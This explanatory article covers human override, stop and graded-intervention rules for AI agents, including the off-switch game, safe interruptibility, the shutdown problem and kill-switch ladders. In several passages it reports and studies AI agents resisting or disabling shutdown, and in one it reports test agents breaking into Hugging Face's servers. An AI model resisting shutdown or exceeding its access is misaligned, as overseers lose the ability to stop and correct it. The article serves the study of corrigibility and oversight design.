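# Human Override and Intervention Rules for AI Systems

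## What an override rule has to settle

An override rule for an artificial intelligence (AI) system specifies who may overrule, restrict or stop the system, on what evidence, for how long, and how normal operation resumes. Some of these rules are written in statutes, company policies or contracts between businesses, while others exist only in software settings. Engineers and lawmakers developed similar rules for railways, chemical plants and aircraft long before anyone needed them for AI. The need grew when companies began letting AI models take actions, such as sending payments or deleting files, as well as answer questions, because an action can cause harm before anyone reviews it.

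### The escalator button

*The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), treats the red button beside an escalator as the simplest case. Anyone present may press it, and nobody needs training to see the danger. But shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, just outside Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders went past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button. Two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on. Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026), drawing on the Boston press, reports that more than a dozen people passed him and that the inspector on duty was working through the station's opening checklist. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.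 In a statement carried in Atlanta Black Star's *'He Was Somebody'* (2026), the transit authority reminded the public that anyone can stop an escalator with the red button at the top or the bottom.

This was a *missed stop*, a failure to intervene when intervention was warranted. Its opposite is the *wrongful stop*, an intervention that was unwarranted or broader than the danger required. Both happen on escalators. For ordinary halts, engineers use a "glide stop", which brings the steps to rest over about a metre and a half, but the emergency button stops them at once and can throw people off their feet. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise its buttons because officials feared pranksters, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the wearer. London's railway byelaws instead punish anyone who sets off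 an emergency system "without reasonable cause".

So a conspicuous button should mean fewer missed stops and more wrongful ones. Boston's transit authority chose to make its buttons more conspicuous by running a campaign telling riders to use them. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July 2026, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. One incident proves little, and the first case may itself have been unusual. Perez cites camera footage studied by Richard Philpot and colleagues, in which at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts, though a quarrel may be easier to interpret than a man lying at the foot of an escalator before dawn. Still, the riders at Davis station were already allowed to press the button, and that alone wasn't enough to get them to do it.

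A missed stop is easier to recognise afterwards than a wrongful one, because somebody got hurt when the button was available. When someone does press the button, a successful stop removes the evidence that would have shown whether it was needed. Either decision should be judged by what the person could have known at the time. If a rider presses the button because a child's scarf seems to have caught, and the scarf then comes free by itself, the press was still warranted.

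### Who is involved, and what they can do

Suppose an online shop lets an AI system handle complaints and pay refunds. The *developer* is the company that built the underlying model, which reads the complaint and drafts the reply. The *operator* is the shop, which put the model to work in its customer service, and the *user* is the customer typing. (European law has its own names for roughly the same roles: the developer is usually the "provider" and the operator the "deployer".)

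The system is an *agent*. Perez uses the term for a system that can plan and carry out complex tasks with limited human involvement because it has direct access to tools such as files, browsers and outside services. The model only produces a request for a payment, and an ordinary program that holds the shop's passwords and digital keys carries it out. The shop can therefore stop refunds by revoking the program's key, even if the model keeps requesting them.

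An *intervention* is any act by which someone changes, limits or ends what the system is doing. A clerk *overrides* the agent when she cancels a refund it has approved and substitutes her own decision. She could instead *restrict* the agent by removing its power to refund more than $50, or *modify* it by changing the threshold at which it treats a complaint as suspicious. A *pause* halts the agent but keeps its state so that it can resume half-finished cases, while a *stop* ends its operation until someone decides to restart it. A *lock* is a restriction on an account, permission or configuration that holds until an authorised person lifts it. *Withdrawal from the market* keeps new customers from getting the product but does not by itself switch off copies already in use.

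These interventions end in different ways, which their names tend to obscure. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Thomas Herrmann (2026) uses "intervention" only for temporary changes after which the automated system takes over again, and he distinguishes these from emergency shutdowns. In one of his examples, the driver of a self-parking car can halt the manoeuvre when she sees a group of small children coming, until they have passed. She can also steer for a while to keep the car off the watered soil around a tree. In both cases the car resumes control afterwards, and the design should make that clear to her so that she cannot forget to switch it back. An emergency shutdown has no built-in ending, so somebody has to decide on the restart. If the rule doesn't name that person, the system either stays off through neglect or is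 restarted by whoever is least willing to wait.

An override rule also has to settle what is being stopped. "Stop the AI" might mean refusing one action, ending one session (a single conversation), locking one user's account, switching off the shop's whole service, or taking down the model, on which many other businesses may rely. People who agree that an AI should be stopped can still disagree widely about which of these to do. In June 2026 the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Perez, the company had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

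### Four questions about any stop

Perez divides the design of a stop into four questions, each with a technical name:

- What can be stopped? ("Technical affordances": at what point in the system, how fast, and with what risk that the halt itself does harm.)
- Who may stop it? ("Interruption authority": under what conditions, and over whose objection.)
- On what evidence? ("Epistemic triggers": the signals that suffice to justify stepping in.)
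- Whose knowledge counts? ("Epistemic standing": who has a say in starting, confirming or contesting the stop.)

Anyone present may stop a whole escalator for everybody's safety when there is an obvious danger. Abruptly halting a chemical plant can release the heat and pressure that the running process holds in check, so trained operators shut it down in a set order, at thresholds that engineers fixed in advance. On a modern train, a passenger can always raise the alarm, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who may carry on to the next platform because people can get out safely there.

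California's rule for oil refineries shows why the question about knowledge should stay separate from the question about authority. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, the state required employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a hazard, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. A worker who smells gas can recommend a shutdown, but her knowledge of the hazard doesn't give her the power to order one.

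All four questions are awkward to answer for AI agents. The developer, the operator and the firms that run the servers can each halt part of the system, but none can halt all of it. Most of the evidence comes from the company whose product is in question. Perez adds that a capable agent, unlike an escalator or a train, might act to keep itself from being stopped. He grants that the experiments behind this worry are stylised and show only that the behaviour is possible, not that it is common.

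### The parts of a complete rule

The four questions mostly concern whether a stop can and should happen. A rule that a tired employee can follow at two in the morning needs more detail, and it must also cover what happens after the stop. A complete rule has nine parts: the action, its scope, the holder of the power, the trigger, the evidence, notice, duration, review and restoration. The trigger is the event that permits or requires someone to act ("the agent has paid the wrong person"), and the evidence is how that person must know it has happened.

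Rule-makers tend to skip the later parts. None of the forty AI laws, standards and company policies that Perez surveyed fully specifies when operation may resume. Older industries learned the importance of these parts, including notice, from accidents. In 2013 a carriage of a London Underground train filled with smoke at Holland Park station. Passengers pulled the alarm, which worked as designed, but nobody told them so. The doors stayed shut, and about thirteen people, some of them children, climbed out onto the track.

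Halting a system can also create danger. In July of the same year, a train loaded with crude oil was parked overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, held partly by hand brakes and partly by air brakes. A locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut down its engine, following the railway's instructions. With no engine running, the air brakes lost pressure and the train rolled into the town, where the derailment and fire killed forty-seven people. Whoever writes an override rule has to define the system's *safe state*, the engineering term for a condition in which a halted system causes no further harm. For a software agent, reaching that state would at least mean dealing with the tasks it has already scheduled and the instructions it has already sent.

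Perez proposes requirements for emergency orders, which officials issue before the usual hearing or proof. Each order would give its reasons, expire after a short period unless the official shows again that it is necessary, and state the conditions for resuming activity and who may certify that they are met. Those affected would get a prompt review. Perez is writing about public orders, but none of these requirements is specific to governments.

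### A rule for the refund agent

Back to the shop. On a Saturday night customers discover that the agent will refund almost any order if they attach a photograph of a dented box, and payments climb from forty an hour to several hundred. A workable rule might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Part | What the shop's rule provides |
|---|---|
| Action | Restrict the agent: it goes on answering customers, but a clerk must approve each refund |
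| Scope | The refund permission only, for all customers |
| Holder of the power | Any support worker on shift may impose the restriction; only the head of payments may lift it early |
| Trigger | Refunds in one hour exceed three times the usual number, or a payment goes to the wrong person |
| Evidence | The payment ledger or a bank record; the agent's own summary is not enough |
| Notice | Waiting customers learn that a person will decide, and by when; the developer receives the logs |
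| Duration | Twelve hours, unless the head of payments renews the restriction and gives reasons |
| Review | Within two days, someone who did not impose the restriction checks whether it was justified |
| Restoration | The shop finds the cause, tests a repair on past cases, and lets small refunds through first |

The shop lets anyone on shift, however junior, cut the agent's permissions because a wrongful stop does little harm there. An honest customer waits until morning for her money. If the agent scheduled operations in a hospital, the same rule could do real damage.

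Two lines of the table conflict. If the restriction lapses on Sunday morning and nobody has found the fault, the agent starts paying out again. The shop could instead keep the restriction until the head of payments lifts it, which would turn it into a lock. For refunds that seems the better default, since delay does so little harm. For a government order against a model that millions of people use, automatic expiry seems better because it guards against a halt that continues after the reasons for it are gone. The choice depends on whether restarting too early or staying halted too long would do more harm.

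The shop must also decide where to halt the agent. Perez lists six possible sites: the model, its connections to tools and services, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them, and the power supply. Stopping the model leaves earlier payment requests in the queue. Cutting off one tool may not be enough, because the program can retry or find another route, perhaps by issuing gift cards. Revoking every credential that can move money is more reliable, but it doesn't recover money already paid. For actions that can't be undone, Perez suggests a delay between the instruction and its effect, but only where the possible harm justifies the wait. Holding each refund for two hours before it settles would give the night shift time to notice a problem.

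The agent also should not be the one to check who is giving the order. In a case documented by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, which Perez cites, a stranger got an agent to shut itself down, delete its files and give him its administrative privileges just by changing his display name to match the owner's. The shop's stop command should therefore go from a verified staff account to the program that holds the keys, and never through the chat window.

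A customer who reports that the shop has refunded her twice has no control over the AI agent, and giving her any would invite abuse. But she may well be the first to notice the error, so a sensible rule would require a person to check the ledger when she writes in and decide whether to intervene.

### Where opinions divide

Few people would object to a shop restricting its own refund agent, but disputes arise when the stakes are higher or the parties want different things. Some hold that people must always be able to stop an AI system, whatever its reasons for continuing. Others reply that a machine should sometimes refuse an instruction or overrule a person, as certified flight-control systems already do. A third group is more concerned with the milder measures that come before a full stop, and wants the intervention to match the danger. Supporters of letting governments order shutdowns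 distrust companies to judge the danger of their own products. Critics worry that officials could easily use this power too broadly, and want strict rules on evidence, duration and review. When the person at risk is the user, such as someone in distress talking to a chatbot, the dispute is about *paternalism*, meaning interference with a person's choice for that person's own good. One side wants the company to step in, and the other would leave the decision to the user. Some of these disagreements are about values and no study will resolve them, but a good part depends on factual claims about how well people use override powers, whether stopped systems stay stopped, and how an interruption affects the person interrupted.

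## The view that people must always be able to stop the system

On the simplest view, people may stop an AI system at any time, whether or not it agrees. The system may object and explain why, but it may not block the stop or work around it. In a 1951 radio talk quoted in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), Alan Turing raised the possibility of keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on industrial machinery, similarly gives the stop priority over every other function. The European Union's AI Act requires a stop button "or a similar procedure" on high-risk systems, though Perez complains that such provisions rarely specify who may press the button.

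### Why the system's agreement should not count

The argument for this view is that developers train a model by rewarding some outputs over others, and nobody can yet inspect the finished model to determine its goals. Suppose the shop's refund agent has learned to close as many complaints as possible, when the shop wanted it to settle them fairly. The two goals produce the same behaviour on most days, so tests don't reveal the difference. When they lead to different behaviour, the shop tries to stop the agent. If the agent accepts only the stops it agrees with, it will judge this one by the faulty goal, which will prevent the shop from correcting it.

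If an agent with sound goals accepts a needless stop, the shop loses some work, but if an agent with bad goals refuses a stop, the loss could be very large. Since nobody can tell which kind of agent the shop has, one that always accepts is the safer choice, provided that stopping it does little harm and the people in charge make reasonable decisions. Even an agent with good goals needs an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a machine that knew exactly what a person valued might still lack some fact that she has, and choose an action she knows to be disastrous.

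An agent can resist shutdown even without a survival instinct, because almost any task goes better if the agent is still running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In experiments, some current models have sidestepped shutdown scripts. Researchers call a system *corrigible* if, in the words of *Absolutist AI* (2023), it "allows its creators to make corrective interventions", which include changing its objectives as well as shutting it down. The 2015 definition by Nate Soares and colleagues, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, also requires that the agent not deceive its programmers, that it tend to repair a broken shutdown button, and that it preserve their ability to correct it as it changes. The difficulty is building an agent that meets these requirements and still does useful work.

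### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the problem as a game between a person and a robot. The robot moves first. It can take an action at once, bypassing the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims to do whatever is most valuable to the person, but it isn't sure how valuable the action is.

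In an invented example, a robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a person who always knows which case she is in, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. The gain of 6 over acting at once is the expected harm she prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a person who makes no mistakes, waiting is never the worse choice, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or harmful.

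People make mistakes, though. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whichever case she is in, waiting is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*.

That exceeds 1 when *e* is below 6/13, or about 0.46. The robot should therefore defer even to someone who is wrong 40% of the time, which seems to support the off switch strongly.

But the result depends heavily on how unsure the robot is. Make it 99 per cent confident that the action is good, and leave everything else alone. Acting is now worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so the robot defers only if the person errs less than about one time in fifty. If it is certain, any chance of human error is enough to make it bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a more general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve:

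incentive to defer = σ² × *s* − |μ| × *c*

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of the action's value, and σ² is the variance, which measures the robot's uncertainty. The term *s* is how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's true value, and *c* is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has a reason to wait when the person's choices track the true value, because they give it information that random presses would not.

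A robot is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where nobody would want the toddler to have an off switch. But a confidently mistaken robot has the same reason to ignore an adult. In their off-switch game, the robot accepts a stop because it has concluded that the person probably knows better, so its acceptance still depends on its own judgement and falls short of an unconditional stop.

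Designers could make the robot less confident than its evidence warrants, but the robot creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Adding more uncertainty reduces that value, and the loss grows steeper as the robot has more actions to choose from. In the model, the person's decision is the only source of information about what she values. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself what to do.

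Ordinary training data could make an AI system more likely to evade human supervision. Developers often ask people to choose the better of two answers, with no option to call them incomparable. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) show that someone forced to make such choices may reasonably pick different answers at different times, which makes her look error-prone to the machine. In their model, a machine that treats her as error-prone and ignores its own uncertainty always evades her supervision.

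### What a machine learns from being interrupted

The off-switch game has a single round, but a machine that learns as it operates can learn to avoid interruptions even if nobody designed it to. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a worker shuts it down and carries it in to keep it dry, so it gets no reward. The average reward for outdoor work is therefore about 0.5, which gives the robot a reason to stay inside.

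Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to keep interruptions out of what the robot learns from. During an interruption, a separate routine, such as "stop moving", replaces the robot's choice of action. They call the robot *safely interruptible* if, after many interruptions, it still learns to act as though nobody would interrupt it again.

Whether forced halts affect what a robot learns depends on the learning method. Q-learning, a standard technique, scores each action by the best thing the robot could do next, so a forced halt leaves the eventual scores unchanged. A related technique called Sarsa uses what the robot actually did next, so forced halts lower the scores of the places where they happen. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by having Sarsa use the action the robot would have chosen on its own.

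Their proofs assume that the designers have given the robot a correct reward function, which people who argue for an unconditional stop doubt. The proofs also require a button that sometimes fails. A robot that people always interrupt in the same place never explores beyond it, so Orseau and Armstrong cap the probability that a press takes effect and raise the cap toward 1 over time. For the most general agent they consider, the cap is 1 − 1/log(*t* + 1) after *t* steps. With natural logarithms, after a million steps about one press in fourteen would still do nothing. Only a robot that is still learning needs this allowance.

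Some learning methods, unlike Q-learning, are not safely interruptible. In one of the small test environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the agent scores highest by taking a detour to press a button that disables its interruption mechanism. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly towards whatever earned more reward, are not safely interruptible as they stand, though a simple modification sometimes makes them so. Developers rely heavily on policy-gradient methods when they train language models with reinforcement learning.

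### Why ordinary preferences lead to the button

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, approaches the problem without any learning at all. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents with fairly innocent-looking preferences will often fail the second requirement. ("Preference" here means only that the agent's decision procedure ranks one outcome above another.)

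Suppose an agent expects to finish 100 cases if nobody presses the shutdown button and 40 if somebody does. The chance of a press is 20 per cent if the agent leaves the button alone and 5 per cent if it interferes. It would finish 88 cases on average by leaving the button alone and 97 by interfering, so if it cares only about finishing more cases, it interferes. If it expected to finish more cases after a press, it would try to cause one. Thornley's first theorem generalizes this, and his second adds that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed. An early version of *The Shutdown Problem* adds that patience makes the problem worse, because the more an agent values the future, the more it will give up to control the button.

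Thorstad lists six assumptions behind the first theorem. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available, and its preferences never form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. It favours a higher chance of a better result, and it is indifferent to shifts in probability between outcomes it ranks equally. It plans by predicting its own later choices, and it judges tampering only by its consequences.

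Thorstad disputes the last of these. His dog would rather keep what it finds in the street, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running and also prefer to obey once someone asks it to stop. The request carries information, since people seldom shout "stop" without a reason, and an agent that cares about human wishes would not treat defying an order as equivalent to other ways of reaching the same result. Thorstad concludes that Thornley's theorem doesn't show that an agent on the verge of catastrophe would be hard to shut down. Anyone who thinks it does must also argue that the agent would be badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them.

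He seems right about that. But his reply relies on the assumption that the agent respects human wishes, and people who want an unconditional stop aren't willing to assume that. The theorem shows what a designer has to change if good values aren't guaranteed.

One approach is to remove the agent's interest in how long it runs. Building on Thornley's work, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent collects as many coins as it can in a game of any length, but doesn't prefer a long game to a short one. Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities. In his example, a game lasts two steps, and the agent can press a button that postpones the shutdown by three more. An ordinary agent presses it and collects more coins, while Cullen's agent leaves the length of the game to chance, however many coins the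 extra time would bring. The designer wants that indifference when a person has ordered the stop, but it's a drawback in everyday work, where taking longer is often sensible.

### Giving the stop command absolute priority

Benavoli and colleagues propose instead that the agent put obeying the stop command before everything else it values. They first consider giving the agent a bonus for obeying, which it would earn by shutting down when a person has ordered a stop and by staying on when she hasn't. The bonus would have to be larger than anything the agent could gain from its task. A bonus of 100 outweighs one task worth 30 but not four of them, and an agent that ignores the order can keep doing more tasks.

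An infinite bonus would solve that problem, but the agent could no longer tell good work from bad, because infinity plus 30 is no larger than infinity plus 5. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a *lexicographic* preference, which keeps two separate scores and compares them the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first is the same. Any option that obeys the command beats any option that doesn't, and among the options that obey, the agent picks the one that does the task best.

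Benavoli and colleagues also explain why a machine might fail to learn this priority from examples. If the training data don't record whether the person had ordered a stop, the machine learns whichever answer was more common, and will either resist shutdown in general or seek it. They would rather build the priority into the machine and let it learn only the value of the tasks. This is hard with a language model, whose behaviour comes almost entirely from training.

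The proposal assumes that the value of obeying a stop does not depend on what the agent is doing at the time, which is plausible for refunds but less so for an agent halfway through landing an aircraft. Benavoli and colleagues answer that an autopilot can hand over to a qualified pilot, and that elsewhere the surrounding equipment must bring the system to a safe state. They can leave the task out of the agent's decision because someone else has already made stopping safe.

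The stop command must also be clear. Absolute priorities give strange results under uncertainty, as Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge with the example of a robot that refuses to drive because "do not kill" outranks fetching coffee and every car trip carries some risk of killing someone. They consider "shut down when told" much less ambiguous. That is true of a wired button, but when an agent receives its instructions by message, a garbled line or an email from an unknown address might be a stop order. If obeying such an order outranks all other work, even a small chance that it is real could justify halting.

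A rule that an agent must obey commands also doesn't ensure that the agent receives them. An agent could obey every command it receives and still talk people out of giving one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) therefore ranks other duties above the task as well, including preserving people's access to the off switch and telling them the truth. But each new duty needs a precise definition, and *Absolutist AI* warns that a system bound by duties will be motivated to find loopholes in them.

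Anthropic has adopted a priority of roughly this kind. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), much of it written by Askell and Carlsmith, describes the character and values that the company wants its Claude models to have. It puts being "broadly safe" ahead of being ethical, and explains this as "not undermining appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI during the current phase of development". This is narrower than a duty to obey, because a model can refuse to help with something without undermining oversight. The word "appropriate" makes the duty depend on who is overseeing the model, and "current phase" suggests that the priority may change as people find better ways to check what a model values. Anthropic adds that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the document, so an operator can't assume that every model from the company follows it. The ranking is also instilled through training,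 so it describes what Anthropic is aiming for and, unlike a lexicographic formula, proves nothing about what the model will do.

### Who is entitled to press the button

All these proposals assume that the person with the switch will use it well. But a machine that accepts every stop obeys whoever holds the switch, who may be a thief or a careless manager. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that corrigibility and net benefit to people are logically independent, so neither guarantees the other. A stop does good only if the person uses it when continuing would be worse than halting, and no property of the machine can ensure that.

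Absolute priority also favours stopping when authorised people disagree. If the head of payments tells the refund agent to continue and a support worker tells it to stop, it stops. Every authorised person effectively has a veto until someone restarts the agent.

An AI system also needs a way to verify who is ordering it to stop. The agent in *Agents of Chaos* failed its owner by obeying an impostor's order to shut down. Orseau and Armstrong want an agent to be interruptible only in the ways its designers specify, such as by a button or a digitally signed message, and not by anyone at any time. But a signature proves only that the sender holds a particular key. The key may have been stolen, or its holder may be exceeding her authority.

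Obeying a stop order differs from leaving the stop mechanism alone. When staff revoke the refund agent's credentials instead of sending it an order, the model only has to refrain from restoring its access or finding another way to pay. This requires less than obeying every message that claims authority, and it is closer to Anthropic's "not undermining".

The usual definitions of corrigibility cover both stopping a system and modifying it, but the two call for different levels of proof of identity. An intruder who stops the refund agent makes the shop lose a night's work, while one who modifies it could have it send him the money. Where a halt does little harm, the shop can accept a stop order on weak evidence of identity. It should demand much stronger proof before anyone changes the agent's instructions or restarts it.

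Organisations often protect dangerous powers by requiring two people to approve their use. Requiring two people to approve a stop can backfire, as the example from the off-switch game shows. Suppose each person independently errs one time in ten. The table gives the average value of waiting under three rules, first with the original loss of 20 from a bad action and then with a loss of 200.

| Rule for stopping | Bad action costs 20 | Bad action costs 200 |
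|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Either of two people can stop it | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| Both must agree to stop it | 5.8 | −4.5 |

With the smaller loss, the choice of rule makes little difference. With the larger one, requiring both people to agree to a stop is worse than switching the robot off at the start, which is worth 0, because one mistaken person can let the bad action through. Letting either person stop the robot keeps most of the value. In practice, two colleagues looking at the same misleading dashboard tend to make the same mistake, so these figures overstate the protection a second person adds. Joint approval makes more sense for a restart or a modification, where one person acting alone could do the damage and waiting for a second person usually does little harm.

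The power to change the rule needs as much protection as the stop itself. A manager who finds the stops inconvenient could take the night shift off the list of people authorised to use them, and a developer could retrain a model to respond to fewer stop commands. Either change would defeat an unconditional stop without anyone refusing an order. If one person can make such a change without others knowing, that person can take away everyone else's right to stop the system.

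## The view that interventions should be graded to the danger

Someone who can only stop an AI system or leave it running has to be fairly sure before she stops it, because a full stop interrupts useful work and may cause damage if the system controls something physical. The harm may grow while she waits for better evidence. People who favour graded interventions want to give her milder options in the meantime, such as slowing the system down or approving its actions one by one. They arrange these measures in *tiers*, from mildest to most drastic. Most proponents keep the full stop as the top tier, so their view is compatible with an unconditional right to stop the system.

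### Between stopping the system and letting it run

Herrmann calls a system's capacity for temporary interventions "intervenability", and presents it as an option between shutting the system down and letting it run as it is. He argues that people tend to avoid the emergency button because the interruption is expensive and the restart takes time, so they put up with the faulty process or find unofficial ways around it.

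One of Herrmann's examples is a truck's brake assistant, which may brake hard when a car joins the motorway just ahead. Some drivers dislike this so much that they switch the assistant off near junctions, and occasionally they forget to switch it back on. He would give them a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time, after which it comes back on and signals that it has done so.

Herrmann distinguishes six levels of intervention and ranks them by how much thought they demand. In a warehouse that uses AI to reorder goods, the easiest is to hold one order until a storm has passed. Entering new data because of an emergency takes a little more thought, and changing the rule for which goods get priority takes more still. The three hardest, in increasing order, are trying out a changed setting, delaying a whole class of future orders, and holding an order on which other deliveries depend.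 Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan their actions and did not test them.

His ranking implies that a mild measure can be harder to get right than a drastic one, which complicates the design of tiers. A small change to a rule may have effects that nobody foresees, while a person who pauses everything only has to decide when to resume. The night shift may therefore be better off with a pause than with fine adjustments.

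Herrmann also offers no test of his claim that people avoid costly stops. A case at the AI developer OpenAI loosely fits it. On 27 June 2026 a security tool alerted the company's staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to AI agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that they did not need to stop the agents' evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In July, OpenAI agents under test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It is unclear whether the cost of stopping influenced the June decision, and the staff may simply have underestimated the danger. But cutting off the message board would have been a much smaller step than ending the evaluation, and they would have needed less evidence to justify it.

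### How machines and chemical plants stop

Engineers have long distinguished between ways of stopping a machine. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Category 0 cuts power to the moving parts immediately. Category 1 stops them under power and then cuts it. Category 2 stops them and leaves the power on.

Cutting the power is the most abrupt way to stop a machine, but it isn't always the fastest. A heavy spinning drum may coast for minutes without power, whereas its motor could brake it in seconds. For an emergency stop, engineers may choose category 0 or category 1, depending on which is safer for the machine. They aren't allowed to use category 2, which leaves the power on, because the machine could start moving again.

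Software agents can stop in similar ways. Killing the program mid-transaction resembles category 0 and may leave an order that the supplier has accepted but that is missing from the buyer's accounts. In a category 1 stop, the program would complete or cancel the open order before losing its access. A pause resembles category 2, since the agent keeps its state and access and can resume at any time. A pause is convenient for a short check but a poor choice if someone else may be controlling the agent.

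Chemical plants also respond to danger in stages. In the arrangement Perez describes, an alarm first gives the operators a chance to correct the problem. If pressure or another measured value still crosses a set threshold, an automatic system closes valves and brings the plant to its safe state. Relief valves and physical containment come next, in case the shutdown fails. In a common design, the plant also goes to its safe state if it loses power or the signal, as when a wire breaks. Even when a US court halts work because of imminent danger, the law requires the court to let the people needed for a safe and orderly shutdown stay on site.

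These layers have failed in ways that matter for AI. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded and the operators blamed a familiar problem with condensate. The cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software built to reprogram the automatic shutdown system. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. So a plant with several layers of protection can still be exposed if its operators misread the alarms that the first layer depends on, or if an intruder controls the equipment behind the next.

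### Ladders proposed for AI

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles for managing AI agents in a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an agreed agenda for AI safety research with more than a hundred contributors from thirteen countries. Principle 8, "interruptibility", requires that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent can't tamper with the controls. Under this principle, developers should build in a range of responses, from throttling (limiting how fast the agent can act) and pausing to isolation and full termination. The operator decides how serious an anomaly must be to justify each one.

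Under Principle 8, whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs is responsible for both halting the agent and, where necessary, undoing its effects. Google Cloud, for example, recommends bundling an agent's actions so that staff can reverse them together. This works for database edits but less well for physical actions, such as sending out goods that have already left the warehouse.

Bengio and colleagues cite the "containment ladder" in AGENTSAFE, an IBM framework. Its lower tiers limit how often an agent may use its tools and block its access to sensitive resources, and its top tier is a kill switch from which the agent cannot recover. The non-profit Partnership on AI proposes a shorter list, in which an agent responds to a failure by stopping, referring the matter to a person, or trying again with a revised plan. These are recommendations, and the companion report describes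 what companies propose or have built but does not measure whether ladders reduce harm.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a paper for policymakers from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, explains that someone could interrupt an AI system at many levels, from the software and communications it uses to the chips and data centres it runs on. Each level has an "intervention owner" with the technical ability to act there, who may not be the AI's developer.

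Feldgoise and colleagues point out that each of CSET's levels offers both narrow and broad actions. The levels are therefore not tiers of severity that rise from software to hardware. A network operator can block one address or cut the connections between a great many, and a data-centre operator can disconnect a single chip or the whole building. Disconnecting one chip may disrupt far less than suspending a popular model's software for every customer.

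The right intervention depends on the incident. If a criminal is using a commercial model, blocking his address or restricting his access may be enough. If an agent has escaped from a test without its operator's knowledge, stopping it may require several broader measures at once and coordination between the companies that control them. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest asking where the incident comes from, what the least disruptive intervention that would halt it is, who owns that intervention and how to reach them, and how to verify afterwards that it worked. A narrow measure that leaves the agent another route doesn't qualify as the least disruptive intervention, because it wouldn't halt the incident.

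Companies have started to sell products of this kind. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs to continue. MuleSoft claims that the order to halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

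### A ladder for a purchasing agent

Suppose a manufacturer of refrigerators uses an agent to buy its parts. The agent watches stock levels, chooses among suppliers and places several hundred orders a week. If it stops for long, the assembly line runs out of compressors. A ladder for it might look like this, with invented figures:

| Tier | Trigger | Who may impose it | Time limit | Notice | Restoration |
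|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Watch:** a separate monitor flags unusual orders | A price or quantity is 20% outside its usual range | The monitor, automatically | One week | Buyer on duty | Ends by itself if no further trigger occurs |
| **Slow down:** at most five orders an hour | Orders in one hour reach twice the usual number | The monitor, or any buyer | One day | Buyer on duty, head of purchasing | A buyer has checked the extra orders |
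| **Require approval:** a buyer confirms every order | The agent picks an unknown supplier, or monthly spending passes 1.5 times the figure in the approved budget | Any buyer | Three days; renewal needs written reasons | Buyers, and suppliers whose orders are late | Head of purchasing reviews a sample of recent orders |
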